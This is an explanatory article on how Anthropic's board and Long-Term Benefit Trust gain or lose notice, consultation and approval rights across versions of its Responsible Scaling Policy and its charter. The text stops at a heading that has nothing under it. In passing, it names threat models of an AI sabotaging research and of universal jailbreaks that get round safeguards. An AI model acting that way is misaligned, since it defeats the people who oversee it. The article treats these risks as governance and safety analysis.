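# The board and Long-Term Benefit Trust's role under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

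## What are Anthropic's scaling policy, its board and its trust?

Anthropic is the American company that develops the Claude family of AI models. In September 2023 it published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary policy for assessing catastrophic risks from its models and deciding whether to go ahead with those models. "Scaling" means making models more capable by training them with more computing power and data. Managers do most of the work under the policy, but two bodies above them also have some say in it. The board of directors oversees the company, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT, or the trust) elects and removes a majority of the directors. The trust has up to five trustees, who have no financial stake in Anthropic. How much say each body has depends partly on the policy, which Anthropic has revised many times, and partly on corporate documents, some of which stayed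 private until October 2026.

### How the policy works

The RSP is built around capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability that call for stronger safeguards once a model reaches them. An example would be the ability to give serious help to someone with basic technical training who wants to make a biological weapon. Anthropic tests its models for such abilities, and its decision on whether a model has reached a threshold is called a capability determination. Before version 3.0 (2026), the policy grouped safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each stricter than the one below it. From version 3.0 on, the policy relies instead on periodic Risk Reports, in which the company explains the risks of its models and the case for continuing.

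The chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) decide whether the company has met the policy's requirements. The RSO is the staff member responsible for carrying out the policy. The board and the trust matter to the extent that the policy, or the law governing the company, requires Amodei and the RSO to involve them.

That obligation can have three strengths: a right to be told of a decision (notice), to be heard before it (consultation) or to block it (approval). Anthropic's corporate arrangements contain an example of each. The company must notify the trust before it transfers a sufficiently capable model to someone else, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis on the forum LessWrong. The trustees must consult the company's directors and chief executive before they appoint a new trustee, as the lawyers who designed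 the trust for Anthropic explained in 2023. Under the charter that loops analysed, nobody could convert the trust's special stock into ordinary stock without the trust's consent.

Notice is the weakest of these, but it is more useful to a body that has another power it can use in response. The trust can replace directors, though this is a slow and imprecise way to stop a particular model release. The trustees would have to act through directors who exercise their own judgment and might disagree.

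### How the trust gets its power

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Under Delaware law, the directors of such a company may weigh its stated public purpose and the interests of people it affects alongside the financial interests of stockholders. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. When Anthropic introduced the trust in 2023, it argued that this legal form was not enough. Directors may consider the public, but they are accountable only to stockholders, who alone can elect, remove or sue them.

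Anthropic gave the trust power over the board through a special class of stock, Class T, which it created at the close of its Series C funding round. Only the trust holds this stock, which carries the right to elect and remove certain directors (the Class T directors). An earlier version of the trust, the Long-Term Benefit Committee, had been in the company's investment documents since 2021 but was not due to elect its first director until 2023.

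The trust gained its power to elect directors in stages. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), who designed and drafted the arrangement as Anthropic's outside counsel, described the original schedule in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The trust would elect one of five directors at first, then two, then three, as time passed or as Anthropic reached fundraising milestones. The board has since grown to seven seats. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter account of the company's final prospectus, the trust has had the right to elect four of the seven since February 2026, but one of those four needs an additional approval. The trust can fill only three seats by itself, so its majority depends on that approval.

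Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Since then, the trustees have chosen their own successors by majority vote, for one-year terms that they can renew without limit. They must give advance notice to the board's Nominating and Governance Committee and hear from the directors and the chief executive, but these steps do not give the company a veto over who joins.

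The trust is legally a "purpose trust", which means the trustees manage it for a purpose rather than for named beneficiaries. The beneficiaries of an ordinary trust can sue if the trustees stray from their duties. Morley and colleagues explained that this trust's agreement gives that power to the company and to groups of stockholders who have held enough of its equity for long enough. They did not mention anyone who could sue on behalf of the public.

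The trustees influence Anthropic through the directors they pick and the advice they give. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), a newsletter article on the company's stock market filing, notes that the filing expressly denies them authority to manage the company day to day or set its strategy.

### Who holds the seats

Four of the five trustee seats had occupants when Anthropic filed its final prospectus in November 2026:

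- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and is the only one of the original five trustees still serving
- Richard Fontaine, who heads the Center for a New American Security, a think tank
- Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, who joined in the summer of 2026
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, who joined in October 2026

The fifth seat became vacant in August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left the trust to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*).

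In early October 2026, loops listed the board's members. Common stockholders had elected Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela Amodei, who is Anthropic's president and chairs the board. Outside investors, who hold the voting preferred stock, had elected Yasmin Razavi. The trust's directors were Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Liddell's place in this group was inferred by elimination, because Anthropic did not say in its announcement who appointed him. The trust's fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May.

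After Kreps left, the trust's directors held three of the six occupied seats. For more than four months of 2026, the trust was entitled to a majority on the board but didn't have one, though it could have gained one by filling the empty seat. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive broke ties if he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the vote. Dario Amodei therefore had the deciding vote if the trust's directors and the other three split evenly.

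### What the stock market listing changed

Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq exchange in November 2026 and rewrote its charter to do so. The main addition is a single share of Class F stock, held by the Founder LLC, a company that the seven co-founders own together. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the American public, gives the share 50.1% of the vote on matters that go to stockholders generally. The share has no claim on profits. Holders of Class A stock, the kind the public can buy, split the other 49.9%.

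The founders' share has no vote on the Class T directors. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 17, kept that exclusion, and Zinner found the same division in the final prospectus, where the general vote elects three directors and the trust elects four. The founders can therefore fill three seats without anyone else's support. One of those seats belonged to the preferred stockholders before the listing, so the outside investors lost a seat while the trust kept its four.

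*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) described two limits on the founders' share. If most of the co-founders cannot agree on how to vote it, its votes follow the split among Class A holders. The share also disappears once the Founder LLC has had fewer than three of the seven co-founders for 90 days. The trust's Class T share has no expiry date. Most of the large corporate investors, including Amazon and Google, hold Class N stock, which carries no vote except where the law requires one.

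### Who can override the trust

Anthropic wrote in 2023 that "failsafe" provisions would let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, and that the required supermajority would rise as the trust gained power. Morley and colleagues described two further routes, in which the trustees could amend the arrangement together with either the stockholders or the directors. The route through the directors was open only until the trust could elect a majority of the board, so on those terms it closed in February 2026.

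Neither account specified the size of the supermajority. The 85% figure often cited in discussions of the trust comes from *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a post on the newsletter AI Lab Watch that quoted the company's charter as it stood in 2024. The charter required either a combination of separate majorities, including half of the Series A preferred stock and 75% of the voting power of the other voting preferred stock, or 85% of all general voting power, excluding the trust's own shares. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* also noted that at least 75% of the board had to support any charter amendment that modified the trust. This condition is hard to reconcile with a failsafe for stockholders, because 75% of a seven-member board means six votes, which would have to include at least three of the trust's four directors.

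There is good reason to doubt that the 85% figure still applies to Anthropic. By September 2026 the company had amended its charter, and loops found nothing in the new text that would let other stockholders override the trust. Converting the Class T stock required the trust's consent as well as supermajorities of several other classes. loops concluded that any power to dismantle the trust had to be in the trust agreement, which was still secret. The listing then changed the share structure again. The summaries of share rights at the front of the S-1 and its third amendment give no override percentage, 85% or otherwise.

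They do introduce Class E stock, which goes to employees other than the co-founders and votes only on "certain limited matters". *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentator's close reading of the filing, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If that is right, the people who can now use the failsafe mostly work at the company, whereas in 2023 Anthropic presented it as a protection for stockholders at large. Outside stockholders could hardly overrule the trust alone, because wherever a rule counts general votes, they cannot reach even a simple majority without the founders. If the old 85% test had survived, the founders would have needed about 70% of the Class A vote on top of their own share.

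### Three documents behind these powers

The rights described so far come from three documents, which differ in legal force and in how easily Anthropic can change them.

| Document | What it is | What it does for the trust | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Scaling Policy | A voluntary company policy | Gives it a role in decisions about risk, which differs by version | Yes, since September 2023 |
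| Certificate of incorporation | The company's charter under Delaware law | Lets it elect and remove the Class T directors, and entitles it to advance notice of certain actions | Yes, now as an exhibit to the S-1 |
| Trust agreement | The document that governs the trust itself | Sets its purpose and the rules for choosing trustees and amending the trust | Yes, since October 26, 2026 |

The notice rights in the certificate do not depend on the RSP. They cover actions that could significantly alter the company or its business. Besides the transfer of a capable model, loops gave the example of a transfer of a majority of the shares. The lawyers who drafted the arrangement, and Anthropic itself, described a right to advance notice, under which the trust can stop such an action only if its directors vote against it. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a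 German version of a Wall Street Journal report, went further and described the trust as able to block important company decisions, but the account from the lawyers and Anthropic is the better guide to the charter.

According to the same report, the trust's terms were still undisclosed on October 22, 2026. Four days later, Anthropic filed its S-1 with 33 exhibits. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found that they included five charter and bylaw documents, the trust agreement, and the founders' agreement.

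Two other agreements may still be private. One is the contract that entitles the trustees to request information and resources from the company. Morley and colleagues called this a broad power, though Anthropic may refuse some requests, for instance to protect confidential customer information. The other is a voting agreement. The trust appeared to be a party to it before the listing, and loops thought it might require the trust to appoint directors in certain ways. Rijo listed neither agreement by name. The information contract matters more for the RSP, because trustees who want to question a decision about a model's risks get nearly all their information about it from the company.

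## What role did the 2023 to 2025 versions give them?

The only approval right the board held throughout 2023 to 2025 was over changes to the RSP, and Anthropic had to consult the trust about those changes. On individual models, both bodies had only a right to be told. Anthropic published four versions in this period: 1.0 in September 2023, 2.0 in October 2024, 2.1 in March 2025 and 2.2 in May 2025. The main change was in version 2.0, which ended the board's approval of the tests for dangerous abilities but required Anthropic to notify both bodies before a release.

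| Matter | Version 1.0 | Versions 2.0 to 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to the policy | Board approves after consulting the trust | Board approves in consultation with the trust |
| Changes to the tests | Board approves, where the change requires a policy update | No role for either body |
| Test results for a model | Both bodies get them "promptly" | Both get a report and management's decision before release |
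| Adequacy of stronger safeguards | No separate right | Both get a report and management's decision before the company proceeds |
| Failures to follow the policy | RSO reports to both | RSO reports to the board only |

### Version 1.0

When Anthropic announced the policy in September 2023, it said that the board had formally approved it and would have to approve any changes after consulting the trust. Version 1.0 listed this requirement as the first of eight "procedural commitments" (Anthropic, 2023). The company also had to publish each update before acting on it.

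The same commitment allowed Anthropic to loosen the rules substantially in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic said it would first consult government authorities and make its case in public as far as possible. The passage mentions neither the board nor the trust, but it is part of the update process, so the board presumably still had to approve such a change.

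Anthropic also committed to share the results of its safety tests "promptly" with its governing bodies, including the board and the trust. The policy set no deadline and did not tie this sharing to a model's release, so the company could have complied by sending results after a launch. The RSO had to report to both bodies every quarter on how the company was carrying out the policy, "explicitly noting any deficiencies", and to tell them sooner about any substantial failure.

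Version 1.0 gave neither the board nor the Trust a specific part in the most urgent decision it described. If a model turned out to have passed the next AI Safety Level during training, Anthropic would lock down access to its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. It would then convene people including the chief executive and the head of information security to decide whether to delete the weights.

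### Why the board stopped approving tests

Under version 1.0, Anthropic had to test its models every three months and after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure of computing power that also counts improvements in training methods. If a model triggered a warning but closer analysis showed that the test had been too cautious, the company had to write new tests and update the policy before it continued training. Anthropic gave "slightly modifying the set of evaluations" as an example of an ordinary update. Updates needed the board's approval, so the new tests did too. The board's power over tests seems to have come from this approval requirement and not from a separate clause.

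The board had little to approve in practice. For the risk of AI acting autonomously, the policy included five sample tasks, such as writing a simple computer worm that spreads to poorly secured machines. Anthropic called these tasks placeholders and expected them to change. For weapons, it had set out only a method for developing tests.

By October 2024, the company had replaced the sample autonomy tasks without updating the policy. In its online version history, Anthropic (2026) lists this among four ways it fell short of the letter of version 1.0, and concedes that the ambiguous text could be read as requiring an update. Anthropic considered the new tests stronger, and they may be. But if the policy did require an update, Anthropic changed its tests without the formal step at which the board would have approved them and the trust would have given its view.

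Version 2.0 removed the requirement for the board to approve tests in advance. In the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), Anthropic argued that tests fixed in advance can miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for advance board approval to be practical. The new version instead required the company to make a positive case that each model was far enough below the capability thresholds.

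This is a reasonable argument against having directors approve every revision of a technical test, but not against having them approve the company's conclusion from the tests. Version 2.0 left that conclusion to the chief executive and the RSO. The board kept its power to approve the thresholds themselves, because they were part of the policy.

### How a release decision worked under version 2

The procedure for a new model had five steps:

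1. Anthropic checked whether the model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had tested fully. This meant a fourfold increase in effective compute, or six months of accumulated improvements from fine-tuning and similar methods. The RSO could also order full testing at will.
2. After full testing, the company wrote a Capability Report, which set out the findings, argued that the model was far enough below the threshold and made recommendations about deployment.
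3. The report went to the chief executive and the RSO, who made the "ultimate determination" and settled any questions about deployment.
4. The company sought comments from internal teams and outside experts. On high-stakes issues, the chief executive and the RSO would "likely" do this before deciding. Otherwise the comments could come later and serve only to improve future assessments.
5. If the two decided to deploy the model, they shared their decision, the report and any feedback with the board and the trust "before moving forward".

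If Anthropic could not make the case in step 2, it had to treat the model as having passed the threshold and apply the stricter ASL-3 safeguards. It then wrote a Safeguards Report for each required set of safeguards, arguing that they were good enough. As before, the chief executive and the RSO decided whether the safeguards met the standard, and informed the board and the trust before going ahead with deployment and training.

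The wording of these duties barely changed over the three versions. In version 2.0, the clause on safeguards required management to share the "Capability Report". This was apparently a drafting error, since the glossary listed both Capability Reports and Safeguards Reports among the documents that the board and the trust received. Version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) corrected the clause to "Safeguards Report", and version 2.2 kept the same clauses on the board and the trust.

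A looser rule applied when a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that were not ready. The chief executive and the RSO could approve interim measures that gave the same level of assurance, such as blocking some of the model's responses or keeping its weights on an isolated network. They had to share their plan with the board and the trust, but this clause did not include the words "before moving forward", so they could have shared it after the measures were in place.

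The duty to give notice also did not cover every release. A model that was not "notably more capable" needed no further testing, so Anthropic had no Capability Report to share. However, six months of accumulated improvements required a full assessment.

### Who heard about breaches

Version 2.0 gave the board a separate role when the company failed to follow the policy. The Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) had to notify the board promptly of any noncompliance that posed a material risk, and update it regularly on substantial cases and overall trends. The RSO could leave cases with minimal additional risk for a quarterly summary.

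Staff could report possible breaches anonymously, but their reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO). Anthropic therefore promised a way to escalate complaints about the RSO's conduct to one or more directors. The policy had no equivalent route for complaints about the chief executive.

The trust had no such rights in versions 2.0 to 2.2. It lost the quarterly reports on deficiencies that it and the board had both received under version 1.0. The changelog for version 2.0 mentions new procedures for internal governance and wider duties for the RSO, but not that the trust would stop receiving these reports. The trustees could still request information under their separate contract with the company if they knew what to ask for, or hear of a problem if a director chose to tell them.

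Anthropic also promised to commission an outside review, about once a year, of whether it had followed the policy's main procedures. It did not commit to giving the results to the board or the trust.

### What notice before release secured

The policy required notice "before moving forward", which gave the board and the trust a chance to object while a model was still unreleased. Version 1.0 did not guarantee this. The policy also gave them the evidence along with the decision. But it set no minimum time between notice and release, so management could have complied by sending a long technical report the evening before a launch. Neither body had to vote, reply or confirm that it had read the report, and management did not have to answer an objection.

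The glossary makes the same distinction between the board, which "approves the RSP and receives Capability Reports and Safeguards Reports", and the RSO, whose duties include approving reports and deployments.

Notice was still more useful to the board than to the trust. A board can instruct or replace a chief executive under its ordinary powers, whatever a voluntary policy says, so directors alarmed by a report could have stopped a release if they had time to meet and a majority agreed. The trust could act only indirectly, through its power over directors.

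The board's right to approve policy changes was firmer, but management could decide what an unclear rule meant before bringing new wording to the board. Where the policy was unintentionally ambiguous, Anthropic would follow the judgment of the RSO or the chief executive and aim to clarify the text in the next update. The company had handled its autonomy tests in much the same way under version 1.0.

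### The change of May 2025

Version 2.2 took effect on May 14, 2025. Eight days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3 safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had not established that the model needed these safeguards but could not rule it out. It had decided to prepare them after launching its previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

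The amendment rewrote a footnote about insiders stealing model weights. Under version 2.1, the ASL-3 security standard covered most insider risk and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 excluded all "sophisticated" insiders. It defined them by access rather than skill, as anyone who had persistent access to systems that process model weights or could request temporary access.

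Anthropic called this a minor revision. In the changelog, it wrote that the weapons threat that most concerned it involved large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It reasoned that this was more likely to result from a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably gets around a model's safeguards, than from one of a relatively small number of employees stealing the model. For models able to automate the work of a junior AI researcher, it saw the main danger as sabotage by the AI itself, which does not require anyone to steal the weights.

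In *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes* (2025), the AI safety researcher accused the company of "quietly lowering the bar at the last minute" to meet its own requirements. Outsiders did not know how many employees had the relevant access, but Greenblatt suspected it could be a large share of the technical staff. The exclusion could also weaken protection against criminal hackers, whom the standard still covered, because hackers often break in through an employee's account. Greenblatt also argued that the theft of a model able to speed up AI research could be dangerous if a less careful developer obtained it.

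The timing also raised the suspicion that Anthropic's security had not met the old standard when the company concluded it could not rule out the need for ASL-3. Greenblatt did not claim to have shown this, and noted that Anthropic might have complied through temporary measures that were too burdensome to keep. If it did rely on interim measures, management owed the board and the trust a plan for them. *Activating ASL3 Protections*, Anthropic's announcement of the new safeguards, does not mention such a plan, the board or the trust. It describes a rule that two people must authorise access to model weights, which would make theft by a lone insider harder, and promises further work on "more sophisticated insider threats".

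The policy required the board to approve the amendment in consultation with the trust. There is no sign that Anthropic skipped either step. However, neither the changelog nor the version history records when the board approved the change, whether any director opposed it or what the trustees advised. They also do not show whether the board and the trust knew how soon the company would have to meet the standard they were being asked to relax.

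Anthropic came closest to an official account of the board's and trust's role when it responded to a different complaint. The journalist Garrison Lovely (2025), in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, pointed out that Anthropic had promised in 2023 to define ASL-4, including its warning-sign tests, before training any ASL-3 model. The company had dropped that promise in version 2.1, arguing that thresholds do not fall neatly into levels and that keeping it would add needless complexity. Asked what a commitment was worth if the company could withdraw it without public scrutiny, a spokesperson denied that the policy could change "at any time" and cited the board's approval and the consultation with the trust.

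Lovely replied that Anthropic should flag more clearly any change significant enough to need the trust's approval. No change needed the trust's approval, because the trust only had a right to be consulted. But the objection about publicity still stands, because the main version history did not mention that Anthropic had dropped the ASL-4 promise. Readers had to find this in the policy's changelog or a marked-up copy of the text.

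## How did the 2026 versions change that role?

In 2026 the board and the trust gained the power to block one kind of decision, but were no longer guaranteed to hear about a new model before its release. Both changes came with version 3.0 of the RSP, a complete rewrite that took effect on February 24. Anthropic then made four smaller revisions: 3.1 on April 2, 3.2 on April 29, 3.3 on May 26 and 3.4 on July 8. The most important for the trust was 3.2, which gave it powers over external review. As of mid-November, 3.4 was the newest version on Anthropic's list.

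### From single models to periodic reports

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) committed the company to withholding any model capable of catastrophic harm until safeguards reduced the risk to an acceptable level. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separated the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic said it could not commit to following alone. It reasoned that if careful developers paused while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace and the world might be less safe.

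This reasoning gives more weight to the argument that a risky release is defensible because other developers' models would pose much the same danger anyway. Under version 3.0, both the board and the trust must approve a Risk Report if that argument plays a major role in the decision.

Risk Reports replaced the Capability Reports and Safeguards Reports, which dealt with particular models. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months. Each report covers every model the company has released and some that only its staff use, and sets out the evidence of dangerous abilities, the safeguards and the remaining risk. The company must also explain whether it thinks the benefits justify that risk. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by AI governance researchers at GovAI, calls the reports valuable for transparency but points out that they still rely largely on self-reporting. Directors and trustees depend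 on the same self-reporting.

### Does notice still come before a release?

Anthropic's experts draft each Risk Report and collect comments from colleagues and usually some outsiders. The chief executive and the RSO then approve it and make the "ultimate determination" on whether the risk assessment is adequate and on any resulting plans to develop or deploy models. Afterwards they must "promptly" share the report, their decisions and the internal comments with the board and the trust. This duty is the same in version 3.0 and in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

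Under versions 2.0 to 2.2, management had to share its decision on a new model with the board and the Trust "before moving forward". The 2026 requirement to share "promptly" after a report is approved is weaker, because it sets no deadline before a launch. A launch can also fall between two reports.

When Anthropic releases a model significantly more capable than its earlier ones, it must publish an analysis of that model's risks. But its duty to send documents to the board and the trust covers only Risk Reports, so directors and trustees may first see this analysis when it is published. The policy therefore no longer guarantees either body notice before a release.

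Almost seven months can pass before a Risk Report has to cover a new model. Since version 3.4, a Risk Report describes the situation on a "coverage date" up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic used all 30 days for its report of August 14, 2026, which had a coverage date of July 15. The wait would be longest if the company released a model just after a coverage date and then took the full six months between reports to publish the next one.

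The rule for launches between reports has changed too. In version 3.0, Anthropic compared a new model with those in its latest Risk Report. By version 3.4, it compared the model with any whose risks it had already analysed in public, including in a system card, the document that accompanies a new model. A series of models, each modestly better than the last, might never require a separate analysis, even if the total improvement was large. The next Risk Report would still have to cover all of these models.

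The board or the trust may hear earlier in two situations. The first is when Anthropic uses a powerful model internally for some time before releasing it. Risk Reports must cover certain internal models, including at least any that the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. In version 3.0 this rule covered significant new risks under any of the policy's thresholds, but by version 3.4 it covered only the risks of sabotage by AI and of automated research. Anthropic can therefore leave an internal model out of its Risk Reports until release if the model's main danger is that it could help with biological weapons.

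The trust may also learn of a model in a briefing. Since version 3.2, the RSP has required Anthropic to brief the trustees regularly on matters related to its Risk Reports, including training, tests and safeguards. These briefings could easily cover an upcoming release, but the policy does not set a schedule for them or link them to launches. The RSP gives the board no equivalent right, though directors can ask management for information under their ordinary powers.

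Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) kept the clauses on the board and the trust but changed one of the documents they receive. Version 3.0 required comments on the draft report from "separate internal reviewers". Version 3.1 requires only "comprehensive internal feedback", which staff may use to improve the report. Directors and trustees still get the comments, but the policy no longer requires the commenters to be separate from the people who wrote the report. Anthropic described the changes in this version as mostly clarifications.

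### The joint approval rule

Suppose Anthropic finds that a new model could help a small group make a dangerous pathogen, and that its safeguards would not reliably prevent this. The release looks unacceptable when judged alone. But if competitors already offer equally capable models with weaker safeguards, Anthropic could argue, in what it calls a marginal risk analysis, that its model would add little to the total danger.

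When such an analysis "plays a major role in a decision to move forward", the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report. Approval by the chief executive and the RSO is not enough. This rule first appeared in version 3.0 and is worded the same in version 3.4. It gave the trust its first veto under the RSP. The trustees can block the report even if every director supports it, without having to persuade or replace any of them.

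Anthropic did not specify who decides whether the analysis plays a major role. The RSO probably does, since the RSO's duties include "making judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". But the RSO is also one of the two people whose authority the rule limits. Anthropic did specify that the RSO, the chief executive, the board or the trust may decide that a public Risk Report is "significantly redacted". It could have let the board and the trust invoke joint approval in the same way.

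The word "major" also gives management some room to avoid the rule. A lower test determines what a Risk Report must contain. If Anthropic considers the risk from the industry's models high and justifies going ahead even "partly" by marginal risk, the report must cover four further topics:

- how Anthropic's models and safeguards compare with those of its competitors
- how that comparison affected the risk assessment
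- any benefits of keeping its current models or developing stronger ones
- what the company has done to warn the public and encourage regulation

A report could therefore discuss competitors at length without approval from the board or the trust, as long as management considered that discussion secondary.

Management would find it harder to hide the argument altogether. Anthropic has promised to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the total. Directors, trustees and at least 200 employees receive the full report, and any of them could object that management had played down the role of marginal risk. However, the directors and trustees might see the report only after management had approved it, and the policy has no procedure for settling such a dispute.

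It is also unclear how the rule applies to a model released between Risk Reports. The rule covers a decision to move forward, but the board and the Trust approve a Risk Report, and the separate analysis of a newly released model is not one. The sensible reading is that management must write a new Risk Report and get it approved before the launch, since otherwise the rule would have little effect. Anthropic did not say this, or say what would happen to the model if either body refused approval.

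The board and the trust have no stated role in related judgments about competitors. In an appendix to the policy, Anthropic promises to delay a model that can automate AI research if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay would last until the company could make a strong case that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. It makes a similar promise for when all such competitors have strong safety measures and its own fall short. Anthropic expects to often lack the information to tell whether these conditions hold, and will then have to use its "best judgment".

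### The trust's powers over external review

In an external review, outsiders read a Risk Report with few or no redactions and assess it. Anthropic describes regular reviews as a goal, but since version 3.0 it has required one only when the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version is "significantly redacted", meaning that an outside safety researcher could not meaningfully judge whether to agree with its conclusions.

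Either the board or the trust can decide that a report is significantly redacted, even if management disagrees. Version 3.4 makes this easier to judge because it requires Anthropic to disclose every redaction and try to give a brief reason. But the company itself decides whether a model is highly capable, which depends on the threshold for automated AI research. A finding of significant redaction leads to a mandatory review only if the company concludes that the model has crossed that threshold.

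Anthropic has redefined the threshold twice. In version 3.0, a model crossed the threshold if it could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. In version 3.1, the threshold was crossed if AI could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if progress was double what the company would expect without significant help from AI. Version 3.4 tightened the second test by requiring progress to also be double the fastest sustained rate that Anthropic has observed without such help.

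Anthropic explained that it wanted the threshold to identify the start of dramatic self-improvement, whereas AI could just be offsetting a slowdown from other causes. That aim is reasonable, but the change also reduced the number of cases in which the board or the trust can force a review by objecting to redactions. The change needed the board's approval, while the trust had only a right to be consulted.

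Version 3.2 gave the trust a more direct way to obtain an external review of a Risk Report. If the trustees request a review of all or part of a report, Anthropic must conduct it. They do not have to show that the report is heavily redacted or covers a highly capable model. The board has no such right. The review can be public or private, and the policy does not make clear whether the trust or Anthropic chooses.

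The trust must also approve the reviewers. Under versions 3.0 and 3.1, Anthropic only had to consult the board and the trust about them, and it still only has to consult the board. Anthropic proposes the candidates, as before, so the trustees can reject a reviewer but cannot appoint their own. Reviewers must have incentives to be candid and expertise in testing for dangerous abilities. They cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with anyone who works there.

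Under this procedure, the reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the trust receiving it. Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. The company hopes reviews will eventually be finished before the two bodies consider a report, but does not yet require this. The trustees ordinarily do not have to approve reports, but if they have to approve one that relies on marginal risk, they can withhold approval until the review arrives.

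Version 3.4 also made clear that Anthropic may give different sections to different outside reviewers, as long as at least one of them sees each section. One reviewer might then assess the tests for biological risk without seeing the argument about the company's overall risk. The trust could object to this arrangement when it approves the reviewers.

Reviewers under this procedure may criticise the report or the company, but must protect confidential information. Some outside reviews have had different terms. According to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), the evaluation organisation METR assessed one section of the August 2026 report under an agreement that let Anthropic veto or redact its review, but Anthropic made no redactions.

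### Breaches and changes to the policy

The policy still entitles only the board, not the Trust, to hear about breaches. Since version 3.0, Anthropic has had to give the board quarterly updates on reports of possible noncompliance, whether or not an investigation confirmed them. If the company confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk, it must tell the board promptly. Staff can take a complaint to the RSO or to at least one executive who does not report to the RSO. If the complaint is about the RSO, staff must be able to take it to at least one director.

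The trust's new briefings cover plans and developments related to Risk Reports, and Anthropic could give them without mentioning a breach. The 2026 versions did not restore the quarterly reports on deficiencies that the trust had received under version 1.0.

As before, the board has to approve changes to the policy but only has to consult the trust about them. This makes the trust's new powers less secure than they look. The board could remove the joint approval rule, or the trust's say over reviewers, even if the trustees objected. The trust probably couldn't replace directors quickly enough to stop the change. Anthropic doesn't have to publish a new version until the day it takes effect, so the public might not learn of the change before then.

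The table compares the rights of the two bodies in all the versions so far.

| Matter | 1.0 | 2.0 to 2.2 | 3.0 and 3.1 | 3.2 to 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release of a much stronger model | Both get test results "promptly" | Both get the report and decision before release | Both get the next Risk Report after management approves it | Same, and the trust gets regular briefings |
| Decision that relies heavily on marginal risk | No separate right | No separate right | Both must approve the Risk Report | Same |
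| Request for an external review of a report | No right | No right | No general right | Trust can require one |
| Choice of those reviewers | No right | No right | Both have a right to be consulted | Board has a right to be consulted; trust must approve |
| Breaches of the policy | Both get quarterly reports | Board gets regular updates | Board gets quarterly updates | Same |
| Changes to the policy | Board approves after consulting the trust | Board approves in consultation with the trust | Same | Same |

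### One release under three versions

Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* on November 30 that Dario Amodei had announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Anthropic had made clear in version 3.1 that it could pause whenever it thought this appropriate. The policy gives the board and the trust no specific role in ending such a pause, so their rights would depend on the rules for an ordinary release.

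In a hypothetical case, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report in mid-January. On March 1 it finishes testing a model that is much stronger than any before it, especially in biology. Management believes the safeguards are good enough and wants to release the model on March 15.

Under version 1.0, Anthropic could have sent the test results to the board and the trust on March 20, after the launch, and arguably still have complied.

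Under version 2.1, management would have had to send its decision and the supporting report to the board and the trust before the March 15 launch. The directors, but not the trustees, could then have stopped the launch.

Under version 3.4, Anthropic would have to publish an analysis of the new model's risks when it released the model. Neither the board nor the Trust would have a right to see this analysis first, though the trustees might have heard about the model in a briefing. They could request an external review in early March, but the only Risk Report available would be January's, which might not cover the model. The next report could come as late as mid-July, four months after the launch.

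Suppose that management doubts the safeguards but wants to go ahead because a competitor's model already gives similar help with biology. Under versions 1.0 and 2.1, neither the board nor the Trust had a specific right to reject that argument, although the board would have had to approve any policy change that management needed to act on it. Under version 3.4, both would have to approve a Risk Report containing the argument. On the sensible reading of the rule, the launch would have to wait for their approval. The trustees could also request an external review of the report and withhold their approval until it was finished.

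All of this depends on management accepting that the competitor's model played a major role in its decision. If management attributed the decision mainly to its own safeguards, it could launch on March 15 without approval from either body.

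## Has this worked as real oversight?

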